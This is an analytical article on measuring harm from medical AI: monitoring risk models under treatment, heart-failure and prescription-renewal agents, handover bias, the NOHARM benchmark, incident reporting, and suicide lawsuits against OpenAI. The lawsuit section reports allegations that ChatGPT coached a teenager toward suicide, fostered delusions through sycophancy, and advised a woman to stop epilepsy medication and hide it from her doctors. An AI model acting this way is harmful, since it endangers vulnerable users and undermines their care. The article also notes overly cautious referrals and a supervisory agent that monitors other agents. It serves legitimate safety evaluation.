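With about 40 patients per group, there is a roughly even chance of detecting a difference between shock rates of 40% and 20%. For rates of 20% and 18%, the same chance requires nearly 3,000 per group. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many patients in either case. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the cases that a sample of practical size can't resolve "regions of indistinguishability". A small but real excess of deaths could easily fall in such a region.

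Their own design assigns predictions at random before anyone has built a model. In sepsis care, that would mean telling clinicians that randomly chosen patients were in danger, so hiding genuine alerts is the more acceptable version.

Ansari and colleagues object even to that, because once clinicians rely on an alert, a patient whose alert is hidden may get worse care than before the system existed. The objection is strong if trials have shown that the alert saves lives. It is much weaker if the evidence of benefit comes from comparing alerts confirmed promptly with those confirmed late, because nobody yet knows whether patients do better with the alert shown or hidden. A hospital could hide alerts for a limited period around the launch, before staff come to depend on them.

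### Watching only the untreated patients

A hospital could check predictions using only patients who never received the extra treatment, since it can't have prevented their outcomes. But these patients aren't representative. Most have low predicted risk, and those with high predicted risk may have gone untreated because they looked well.

In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues prove that monitoring only untreated patients can still work if the hospital tracks calibration at each level of predicted risk instead of overall accuracy, and if one of two conditions holds. Either treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared alike without treatment, or the difference between the untreated patients and everyone else stays constant over time.

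Suppose that 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% would go into shock without extra treatment. Clinicians treat the ones who look worse, so only 30% of the untreated patients go into shock. If that figure later rises to 45% and clinicians still choose whom to treat in the same way, the true risk has risen by 15 points, to 55%, and the model is out of date. But if clinicians come to trust the alert and treat all but the healthiest patients, the rate of shock among untreated patients might drop to 20% even though the model is as good as ever.

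Feng and colleagues watch for such changes with a cumulative sum chart, as Steiner and colleagues did for surgeons. For each untreated patient, the simplest version takes the outcome, 1 or 0, and subtracts the risk expected from earlier patients with similar predictions. It adds up these differences from every possible starting point and raises an alarm if any sum strays too far from zero. The researchers set the limit by simulating many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed.

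The monitoring chart was tested on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using records of 2,434 patients. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and many patients had been exposed to the virus. The chart could not show which of these changes had set off the alarm.

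This method works less well when clinicians trust the model and act on its alerts, because few high-risk patients are left untreated to monitor. In one set of simulations, where the model decayed most for high-risk patients, the method took longer to detect the decay when trust was higher. A rival method that gives extra weight to patients who were unlikely to go untreated failed completely when trust was high.

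### Choosing what the alarm should detect

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several cumulative sum tests for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Clinicians could respond to a prediction by booking an early follow-up appointment. The tests looked for three kinds of failure:

- Average positive or negative predictive value falls below a set level.
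- Either value falls below its level in a particular group of patients.
- Predicted risks are too extreme for some group, such as a prediction of 90% where 70% return.

In simulations, a test that ignored the effect of treatment was the quickest to raise an alarm when the model got worse for everyone, partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the tests that accounted for treatment, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting decline in the model.

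Randomising patients to the two kinds of follow-up sped up detection when the decay affected patients on the less common option, because it put more patients there, but slowed detection when the decay affected those on the more common one. A hospital might randomise follow-up appointments, but it could hardly randomise antibiotics for suspected sepsis. Without randomisation, these tests again need treated and untreated patients to be comparable.

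Ansari and colleagues raise a different objection, that the tests can detect a change in accuracy but not measure its size, so a hospital can't tell whether to adjust the threshold or abandon the model. They add that the tests of predictive value apply only when the treatment is introduced together with the model, and doctors were giving antibiotics for sepsis long before these models were introduced.

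### Telling sicker patients from a worse model

Even after a perfect correction for treatment, accuracy may change because the hospital's patients have become sicker, not because the model has got worse. Van Amsterdam argues that a change in case mix affects measured performance differently depending on whether the model predicts an outcome from its causes or its effects.

A model that estimates the risk of a future heart attack from age and cholesterol predicts an outcome from its causes. Suppose such a model correctly gives half of a clinic's patients a 10% risk and the other half a 40% risk. The clinic then starts taking higher-risk patients, until 90% are in the 40% group. Both groups still have heart attacks at the predicted rates, so the model is still calibrated. But the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, because most patients now have the same risk and the model can't rank them against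 one another.

A model that looks for existing sepsis using signs such as fever predicts a cause from its effects. Suppose it flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without, on every ward. On a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, 30% of flagged patients have it. On a ward where 20% have sepsis, 67% of flagged patients do. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC are the same on both wards, but a model that reports a 30% risk for flagged patients on both is badly calibrated on the second.

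So if a model predicts from causes, a falling AUC is not alarming as long as calibration holds, but a loss of calibration deserves investigation. The reverse is true for a model that predicts from effects. If neither measure changes at a new hospital, van Amsterdam takes this as a sign that the patients there were not meaningfully different. That result is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than if one measure had changed and the other had stayed stable.

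He checked part of this against 1,170 studies that had retested cardiovascular disease models on new patients. Changes in AUC varied about eight times as much (interval 3.4 to 15.1) for models that predict future events as for those that diagnose existing disease. The difference is in the expected direction, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and none of the data covered calibration.

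This rule is hard to apply to sepsis alerts because their models often combine causes, such as age and chronic illness, with effects, such as fever and low blood pressure. A change in case mix or successful treatment can then affect both measures, so an evaluator has to account for prevented events before interpreting the pattern. For a mixed model, it is more reliable to hide a few alerts at random and compare outcomes among similar patients before and after the apparent decline.

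## Autonomous agents for heart failure and for prescription renewals: opposite kinds of patient selection

The hospital systems described so far gave warnings or advice, and a clinician decided what to do. Two American programmes aim to let AI agents make some decisions about patients' drugs themselves. One is for people with heart failure, many of whom will die within a few years whoever treats them. The other renews routine prescriptions for people already taking a drug for a chronic condition, few of whom will come to serious harm in the following weeks. A raw count of deaths will tend to make the first agent look dangerous and the second look safe.

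### An agent for heart failure

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, runs a programme called ADVOCATE. ARPA-H originally invited proposals for an agent that could help people with heart failure or a past heart attack by writing and modifying prescriptions, arranging appointments and recommending when a human should step in. It has since chosen the teams for the four-year, $62.7 million programme.

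Three companies are building agents that care for people with heart failure between visits. Atman Health's agent will talk with patients and choose the questions most likely to be useful. Tempus AI is extending its existing patient app. Updoc separates the software that talks with patients from a set of clinician-written rules that checks every action before it happens. Stanford University is building a supervisory agent to monitor the others for unsafe recommendations. It will use three stages, each using more resources than the last: a filter for unusual outputs, a check against rules, and an auditing agent that explains each judgement. The companies have 24 months from contract award to apply for authorisation from the FDA, which regulates medical devices. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently assess the results.

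Duke University and the health insurer Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in practice. According to ARPA-H, Kaiser plans both "shadow-mode" deployments and pragmatic randomised trials, which take place in ordinary care. In shadow mode, an agent makes recommendations that don't affect the patient. This can expose absurd advice, but the patients' outcomes still result from their clinicians' care, so estimating how many would have died on the agent's doses is as hard as it was for the AI Clinician. The randomised trials are therefore the best opportunity for a fair comparison with usual care. ARPA-H did not specify the trials' comparison group or outcomes when it announced them.

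The comparison group matters because nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and a patient there may see a family doctor a few times a year. An agent could do worse than Kaiser's heart specialists and still save lives in such a county, so a trial at Kaiser alone would not show whether rural patients should have it. Duke's consortium includes five health systems with large rural populations. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* says that registries run by the American Heart Association will provide "real-world benchmarks" for the agents. One of them, Get With The Guidelines, mainly covers hospital patients. People who have just been in hospital with heart failure are in more danger than most of those living with it at home, so an agent that recruits its patients from clinics would compare well with that benchmark even if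 it prevented no deaths.

Suppose an agent looks after 4,000 people, 12% of whom (480) would die within a year under usual care. If the agent lowers the death rate to 10%, 400 people still die in its care, and if it raises the rate to 14%, 560 die. A trial would need roughly 4,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points in either direction, and about four times as many for a one-point change. Counting hospital admissions as well as deaths would reduce the number of patients needed. But an agent that detects problems early may send more people to hospital, so a rise in admissions would be as ambiguous as a rise in calls to a rapid response team.

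### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah can waive some of its own regulations so that companies can test AI under state supervision. In January 2026 it allowed the company Doctronic to use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient answers a chatbot's questions, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's own doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state has since approved other pilots:

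| Pilot | What the AI may do | What it may not handle | Review at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | Controlled substances, injections, drugs that need routine laboratory tests, short courses of antibiotics | A doctor approves every renewal |
| Legion | Renew psychiatric drugs | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics | A doctor reviews the first 250 requests |
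| Nolla | Issue first prescriptions for acne treatments applied to the skin | Severe acne, drugs taken by mouth | A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients |

Legion's system must also pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla's pilot began in September 2026. After the first 100 patients, its system will prescribe on its own for another 500 while a doctor reviews the decisions daily, according to ASCO AI's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). If none of those 500 suffered serious harm, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%.

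Results so far come only from Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information for the rest, which went to a second doctor. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. The system referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

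The 97% figure favors the system because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so second opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. For every 1,000 requests, the first doctor hesitated over about 65 of the recommended renewals, and neither doctor approved about 22 of them. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how patients fared, and the published results don't include that information. Doctors who approve a renewal from the information the chatbot collected can't know what the chatbot failed to ask. The state has begun an independent review of the data, and Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) describes outside evaluation of the newer pilots.

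### Why the renewals will look safe

The rules exclude many of the patients most likely to come to harm. Suppose that 2% of all adults in the state who take long-term medication have a serious medical event within 90 days, but only 0.5% of the patients the AI is allowed to handle would have one if their prescriptions were renewed in the ordinary way. Among 10,000 AI renewals, 50 such events would then be expected. If 80 occur, the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.6. An evaluator who used the statewide rate as the baseline would expect 200 events and report a ratio of 0.4, which would make the AI's results look excellent.

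Patients also choose whether to use the service, and those who can use a website and describe their own symptoms may be healthier than others on the same drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives "an unknown self-selection bias in users" as one reason why nobody can yet describe the system's safety with confidence.

The Office proposed more exclusions in the same memo. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. Before renewing blood thinners such as apixaban, its system would ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting drugs, and refer patients to a doctor if they answered yes to any of these. These precautions are sensible, but they would also leave a healthier group of patients. The rate of harm among renewals could then fall between spring and autumn even if the software had not improved.

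Doctronic hopes to add drugs to the list, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Evidence from the current list can't support that step by itself, because the system has not handled patients on the excluded drugs, so the data don't meet the overlap requirement for those patients.

The first phase also cannot show what happens when the system acts alone, because a doctor approves every renewal and patients' outcomes reflect the doctor's judgement as well as the software's. State officials have described a second phase in which a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the AI issues them, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. The difference matters for rare mistakes. If one renewal in 500 contained a dangerous error, 5,000 renewals would contain ten such errors on average, and a 10% sample would catch one of them.

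### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and possible interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the system makes such an assessment in every phase and that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards.

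The two sides partly used different comparators. The board compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at each refill. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared it with what often happens now, when a covering doctor works through a queue of requests or a pharmacist gives an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. Some people may otherwise get no refill at all, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The Office cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking medication as prescribed. That figure is a poor guide to what easier refills would achieve, because people skip medication for many reasons and those who skip it may already be sicker or poorer.

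The Office concedes to the board that missing records matter more in long-term care than in an emergency department. An emergency doctor without the patient's records can still examine the patient. In long-term care, the right decision often depends on how blood pressure or kidney function has changed since the last visit, and a chatbot with a list of dispensed drugs doesn't have that information. The Office's memo therefore recommends encouraging patients to share their health records or book a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either.

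The harm that worries the board would be hard to find in the pilot's data. If a patient stays on a drug that no longer controls her blood pressure and has a stroke two years later, the stroke will look like the result of her illness, and a 90-day count of bad outcomes will not include it.

### Counting patients whom the agent hands over

Both programmes rely on the agent to pass difficult cases to a human, so the patients most likely to die are left out of the agent's record, as they were with the British trainee surgeons.

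Suppose a trial assigns 5,000 heart failure patients to an agent and 5,000 to clinicians, at random. The agent recognises trouble too late and hands over 1,000 patients when they are already very ill:

| | Patients | Deaths within a year | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the agent, never handed over | 4,000 | 250 | 6.25% |
| Assigned to the agent, later handed over | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |
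| Assigned to clinicians | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

If each death counts against whoever was in charge at the time, the results are:

agent: 250 / 4,000 = 6.25%

clinicians: (350 + 500) / (1,000 + 5,000) = 14.2%

The agent seems more than twice as safe as the clinicians. Counting everyone by the care they were first assigned to, which trial statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis, reverses the result:

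agent: (250 + 350) / 5,000 = 12%

clinicians: 500 / 5,000 = 10%

There were 100 extra deaths among the agent's patients. The difference of two percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 3.2, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Leaving out the patients who were handed over would also hide the harm, because the agent's death rate would then be 6.25%, compared with 10% without the agent.

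Blaming the agent for all 350 deaths after a handover would be just as wrong, because these were its sickest patients and many would have died anyway. Because the trial assigned patients at random, about 500 of the agent's 5,000 patients would have died under the clinicians' care. If the 4,000 who stayed with the agent would have fared the same either way, they would account for 250 of those 500 deaths, and the 1,000 it handed over would account for the other 250. The baseline risk of the patients handed over would then be 25%, and the late handovers would account for 100 of the 350 deaths.

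Sharing clinicians between the groups can bias even this analysis, because the agent's handovers take time away from patients in the comparison group. If this caused 50 extra deaths in that group, the difference between the groups would shrink from 100 deaths to 50, even though the agent had harmed more people. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual patients avoids most of this problem, but the trial then needs more patients.

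Analysis by first assignment also dilutes harm when few people use the agent. If only half of those assigned to it ever do, a difference of two points across the whole group could mean a difference of four points among users:

effect among users = difference between the assigned groups / share who used the agent = 2 / 0.5 = 4 points

This calculation assumes that offering the agent has no effect on people who ignore it and that nobody in the comparison group gets access. A safety evaluation should report both figures. It shouldn't simply compare users with non-users, because people who choose to use an agent may already have been healthier or more worried.

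In Utah, the equivalent is to count every patient from the moment they ask the AI for a renewal, including the 28% it refers to a doctor. If someone runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for the appointment and has a stroke, the stroke belongs in the AI's record. The state also needs a comparison group, which it could create by randomly sending some eligible requests straight to a doctor.

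### Errors of omission

An agent may harm a patient by doing something dangerous or by failing to do something necessary. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured both kinds of error in the advice of language models. They based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a nine-point scale. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors who rated the action gave it the most extreme score.

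The benchmark's current version covers 20 leading language models and four specialised medical tools. Following a system's advice directly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These figures may overstate the danger, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it, and a doctor reading the advice might supply the missing step. They also measure potential harm as judged by experts, not actual injuries to patients.

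Wu and colleagues included a baseline of doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model would have reduced that risk by a third. But the cases came from patients who already had a doctor, so doing nothing is the wrong comparison for them.

The researchers therefore ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors each answered six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with a chat assistant based on GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI. Many doctors didn't use it when they could, and the gap was wider when the researchers compared answers by actual use, but randomisation protects only the comparison by assigned condition. Even with help, the doctors often left out good suggestions from the assistant, and they scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone.

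Omissions are especially hard to attribute when patients are very sick. If an agent doubles a dose by mistake and the patient collapses that night, someone will probably investigate. If it fails to start a drug that would have kept a heart failure patient alive, the patient dies of heart failure, as many such patients do. Reviewing suspicious deaths one at a time would therefore miss omissions, which are more common than errors like the doubled dose. Comparing death rates between the groups patients were first assigned to would count deaths from both kinds of error.

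### What a trial of one version shows about the next

By the time a trial of an agent reports its results, the developer will probably have replaced the tested version. After doctors found many of Doctronic's referrals overly cautious, its co-founder said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system renewed all of those cases, its renewal rate would rise from 72% to about 81% of requests. The additional patients would be ones the tested version had sent to a doctor.

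Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what an earlier randomised trial can establish about a model it didn't include. Besides assuming that a model affects patients only through its output and through how well it performs overall, they make three assumptions:

- If two models give the same output for a patient, the more accurate one leads to an outcome at least as good, because staff trust it more.
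- One output is neutral, such as giving no alert. When the model gives it, staff behave as they would without any model.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum. For survival these are 0 and 1.

Suppose a trial tests an alert in two groups of 1,000 similar patients, one with the alert and one without. The tested version alerts staff about the 200 patients with the highest risk scores:

| Patients, by risk score | Survivors without alerts | Survivors with the tested version |
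|---|---|---|
| Highest 100 | 60 | 75 (alert) |
| Next 100 | 80 | 85 (alert) |
| Middle 300 | 270 | 270 (no alert) |
| Lowest 500 | 490 | 490 (no alert) |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 920 |

A more accurate new version alerts staff only about the highest 100. At least 75 of these patients will survive, because the new version gives the same alert and staff trust it more. The next 100 no longer trigger an alert, so 80 of them survive, as in the group without alerts. Nothing changes for the rest:

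lowest: 75 + 80 + 270 + 490 = 915 survivors

highest: 100 + 80 + 270 + 490 = 940 survivors

The new version is therefore better than no alerts, with which 900 patients survived, but it could be slightly better or slightly worse than the version in the trial.

Suppose the developer lowers the threshold instead, so that a new version also sends alerts about the middle 300. No patient like these had an alert in the trial, so under the assumptions, anywhere from none to all of them could survive. The total could be anywhere from 650 to 990, a range too wide to be useful. Doctronic's plan to renew more prescriptions raises the same problem, because in a trial of the cautious version, the AI would not have renewed prescriptions for any patients like those the plan would add.

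A trial of two versions can test some of these assumptions. If patients for whom both versions give the same output do worse under the more accurate one, the first assumption is false. If patients without an alert have different outcomes under the two versions, the second is false, perhaps because staff relax when a system they trust gives no alert. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several versions in one trial for this reason, and also because more kinds of patient then receive each output.

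The first assumption is doubtful even for a good model, because staff who trust it may also follow it when it is wrong. In a follow-up, *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), who include both earlier researchers, instead assume that greater trust helps patients when a prediction is correct and harms them when it is wrong. They also assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.

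This narrows the range for the middle 300 a little. Suppose records show that 60 of them had the condition the alert is meant to detect, of whom 40 survived, and that 230 of the other 240 survived. For the 60, silence was wrong and an alert is correct, so at least 40 would survive with the new version. For the 240, silence was correct, so at most 230 would survive. The total number of survivors would therefore be between 40 and 290, instead of between 0 and 300. The range is still very wide because the assumptions don't limit how many people a false alarm could kill.

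Zhang and colleagues say their method is most useful when researchers know the correct answer for every patient in the trial. The prediction must not change that answer. Predicting a diagnosis visible on an X-ray doesn't change the diagnosis, but predicting that a patient will get worse this month could change the outcome, since the agent is supposed to prevent it. Agents that hold conversations are harder to evaluate this way because two versions will seldom produce the same output. An evaluator would have to reduce each conversation to a decision, such as renewing a prescription or referring the patient, and assume that the rest of the conversation doesn't matter. After a large change to an agent, a new trial is safer than relying on these ranges.

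### Incident reports

Outside trials, regulators rely heavily on reports of individual incidents. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device must report a death or serious injury to the FDA if information reasonably suggests that the device "may have caused or contributed to" it. A design fault or a user's mistake can count as a contribution. The manufacturer does not have to report if someone qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that the device played no part.

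The European Union's medical device rules cover incidents that directly or indirectly led, or might have led, to death or serious harm. The manufacturer must report a serious incident once a causal link is established or "reasonably possible", and must also report if it is unsure whether the incident qualifies. The EU's AI Act applies a similar test to other high-risk AI systems.

Under these rules, reporting depends on whether the device could have played a part, not on how likely the patient was to survive without it. That standard is sensible for an early warning, and much lower than the proof of cause a court would want in a lawsuit over a chatbot. But it probably works worst for the sickest patients. When someone with advanced heart failure dies, a doctor can easily conclude that the agent had nothing to do with it, so deaths caused by the agent's omissions may never be reported. A severe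 reaction to an AI-prescribed acne treatment in a healthy young adult is much more likely to be reported.

It is also unclear how far the American rules apply in Utah. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The state collects its own reports. About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if every incident were reported, zero reports among 250 patients would be compatible with a risk of about 1.2%, and zero among 10,000 with a risk of 0.03%. Complete reporting is unlikely, since a doctor who treats a bleed may not know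 that an AI system renewed the patient's blood thinner two months earlier.

Reports can't give a rate without a denominator, meaning the number of patients who used the system and for how long. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of deaths among users of a heart failure agent in a year, and these patients' baseline risk is 9%:

| Patients | Share of deaths reported | Deaths | Expected deaths | Observed-to-expected ratio |
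|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 360 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 80 | 90 | 0.89 |

The same 40 reports could come from an agent that raises the death rate or from one that lowers it. A sudden increase in reports is also hard to interpret, because it might result from more harm, more users or a newspaper story that prompted people to write in.

A single report can still expose a specific fault, such as a drug interaction that the software doesn't check for, and the developer can fix it without knowing how many people it has affected. To find out whether patients are dying more often than expected, an evaluator needs a list of everyone who was assigned to the agent or asked it for a prescription. Matching that list against official death records would reveal deaths that nobody reported.

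## Deaths after chatbot conversations: base rates, prior vulnerability and legal cause

No dataset links the hundreds of millions of people who use general-purpose chatbots to death records, so the public learns about possible harm mainly from lawsuits, each about one person. Since August 2025, families and users have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over suicides, delusions, a killing and medical advice. Their claims about cause are allegations, and OpenAI disputes them in the case it has answered most fully.

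### The lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first of these suits after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from the people he loved, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They describe his death as a predictable result of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT.

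OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company's lawyers also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). They blamed the harm partly on his "failure to heed warnings" and on other people's failure to respond to his distress. The family's lawyer answered that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" (1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*).

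In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others in the order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The petition to group them covered eight cases. Five concern suicides of people aged 16 to 48, and three concern people who survived what the plaintiffs call AI-related delusional disorder. The plaintiffs blame design choices such as a memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy and a tendency to agree with whatever the user felt.

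All eight cases involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. This pattern is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default until August 2025. Most people who died in those months after using ChatGPT would have used GPT-4o whether or not it was dangerous. The number of weekly users also grew by more than 200 million between March and August 2025, so more deaths among users were to be expected.

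Some claims involve psychosis or bipolar disorder. One college student alleges that ChatGPT pushed him into psychosis, and doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in hospital. Mania can make people write at all hours and believe they are destined for greatness, so long, grandiose conversations with a chatbot may be an early symptom of the illness, a cause of the episode, or both. Bipolar disorder often first appears in the late teens or early twenties, so some students will become ill soon after they start using a chatbot heavily, even if the chatbot has no effect on them.

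Not every plaintiff describes earlier problems. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. OpenAI could hardly answer this claim as it answered the Raines. But about half of Americans who die by suicide have no known mental health condition, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so the lack of a history is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused his death than it seems.

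The claim closest to the medical cases elsewhere in this field concerns Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in late October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the drug that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*). Her daily dose fell from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

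State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can try to prove deception from what the company told the public and what it knew, without having to prove, as the families do, that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

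### How many deaths to expect if the chatbot does nothing

About 8.9 people in every 100,000 died by suicide worldwide in 2021, the latest year with global estimates, according to UN News (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If they die by suicide at the global rate:

expected deaths = 900,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 80,100 a year

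For a billion users the figure is 89,000. That is about 1,700 a week, with no effect from the chatbot at all.

The expected number of suicides depends heavily on who the users are, including their region, age and sex. Regional rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 people a year in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would mean between 36,000 and 103,500 suicides a year among 900 million users. The plaintiffs' petition cites 67.7 million weekly users in the United States, where the rate is about 14 per 100,000, so roughly 9,500 suicides a year would be expected among them.

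Even the global rate is uncertain. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that only 86 of 183 member states have death records good enough to use directly. Rates for the rest, where about 61% of suicides occur, have to be estimated with statistical models. Officials also often record suicides as accidents or deaths of unknown intent. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 800 more people would die each year, too few to detect in these figures.

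A list of cases therefore can't show whether the chatbot does harm overall. Take 80,000 expected deaths and three invented possibilities:

| | Deaths the chatbot causes | Deaths it prevents | Total deaths among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Harm overall | 2,000 | 500 | 81,500 |
| Benefit overall | 2,000 | 6,000 | 76,000 |

In the last two rows, the same 2,000 families have lost someone because of the chatbot. The people it saved don't appear in any lawsuit, and most may not know they would otherwise have died.

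The small number of lawsuits does not prove that chatbots are safe. There are only twelve coordinated suits compared with 80,000 deaths, but most bereaved families will never read the conversations, and few of those who do will sue. Like incident reports about medical devices, lawsuits cover an unknown share of the relevant cases.

### OpenAI's count of users at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week.

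OpenAI warns that its detection system flags some conversations wrongly, and when an event is rare, even a few errors can greatly distort the count. Suppose that 500 of every million users are planning suicide, and the system detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.11% of everyone else, or about 1,100 people, it flags 1,500 in total. That is 0.15% of users, but only 27% of those flagged are planning suicide. With other error rates, the true number could be higher than the number flagged.

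More than 1% of American adults say in government surveys that they made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with as many users as ChatGPT will have some suicidal users. The 0.15% estimate therefore isn't evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, but it shows that OpenAI serves a very large high-risk group.

It also shows why a conversation shortly before a death proves little by itself. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's lawsuit over her daughter's death. If a quarter of the users who die by suicide mentioned their suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in their last days, even a chatbot with no effect on anyone would leave about 20,000 such conversations a year.

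### What the text of a conversation adds

Chat logs contain evidence that death counts lack. Their dates show whether a suicide plan existed before the chatbot's replies or formed after them. The logs also show whether the user raised suicide first, whether a reply discouraged the user from telling someone, and whether the user then did what the reply suggested. These details can narrow the estimated range for the probability of causation.

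Wan's parents' account of her death would be unusually easy to check in this way. A tapering schedule is specific advice, and pharmacy records or blood tests could show whether she followed it. The danger of stopping a drug that prevents seizures is also well understood. There is no comparable test for philosophical conversations about suffering, because a reader can't measure how far they changed a teenager's mind.

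But the Wan claim could still fail in two ways. She might have stopped the drug without the chatbot, or she might have died while still taking it, since roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies suddenly and unexpectedly each year. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she would have kept taking the drug without the advice, and a 67% chance that she would then have lived. The chance that both are true is 47%, slightly less likely than not, even though each is more likely than not.

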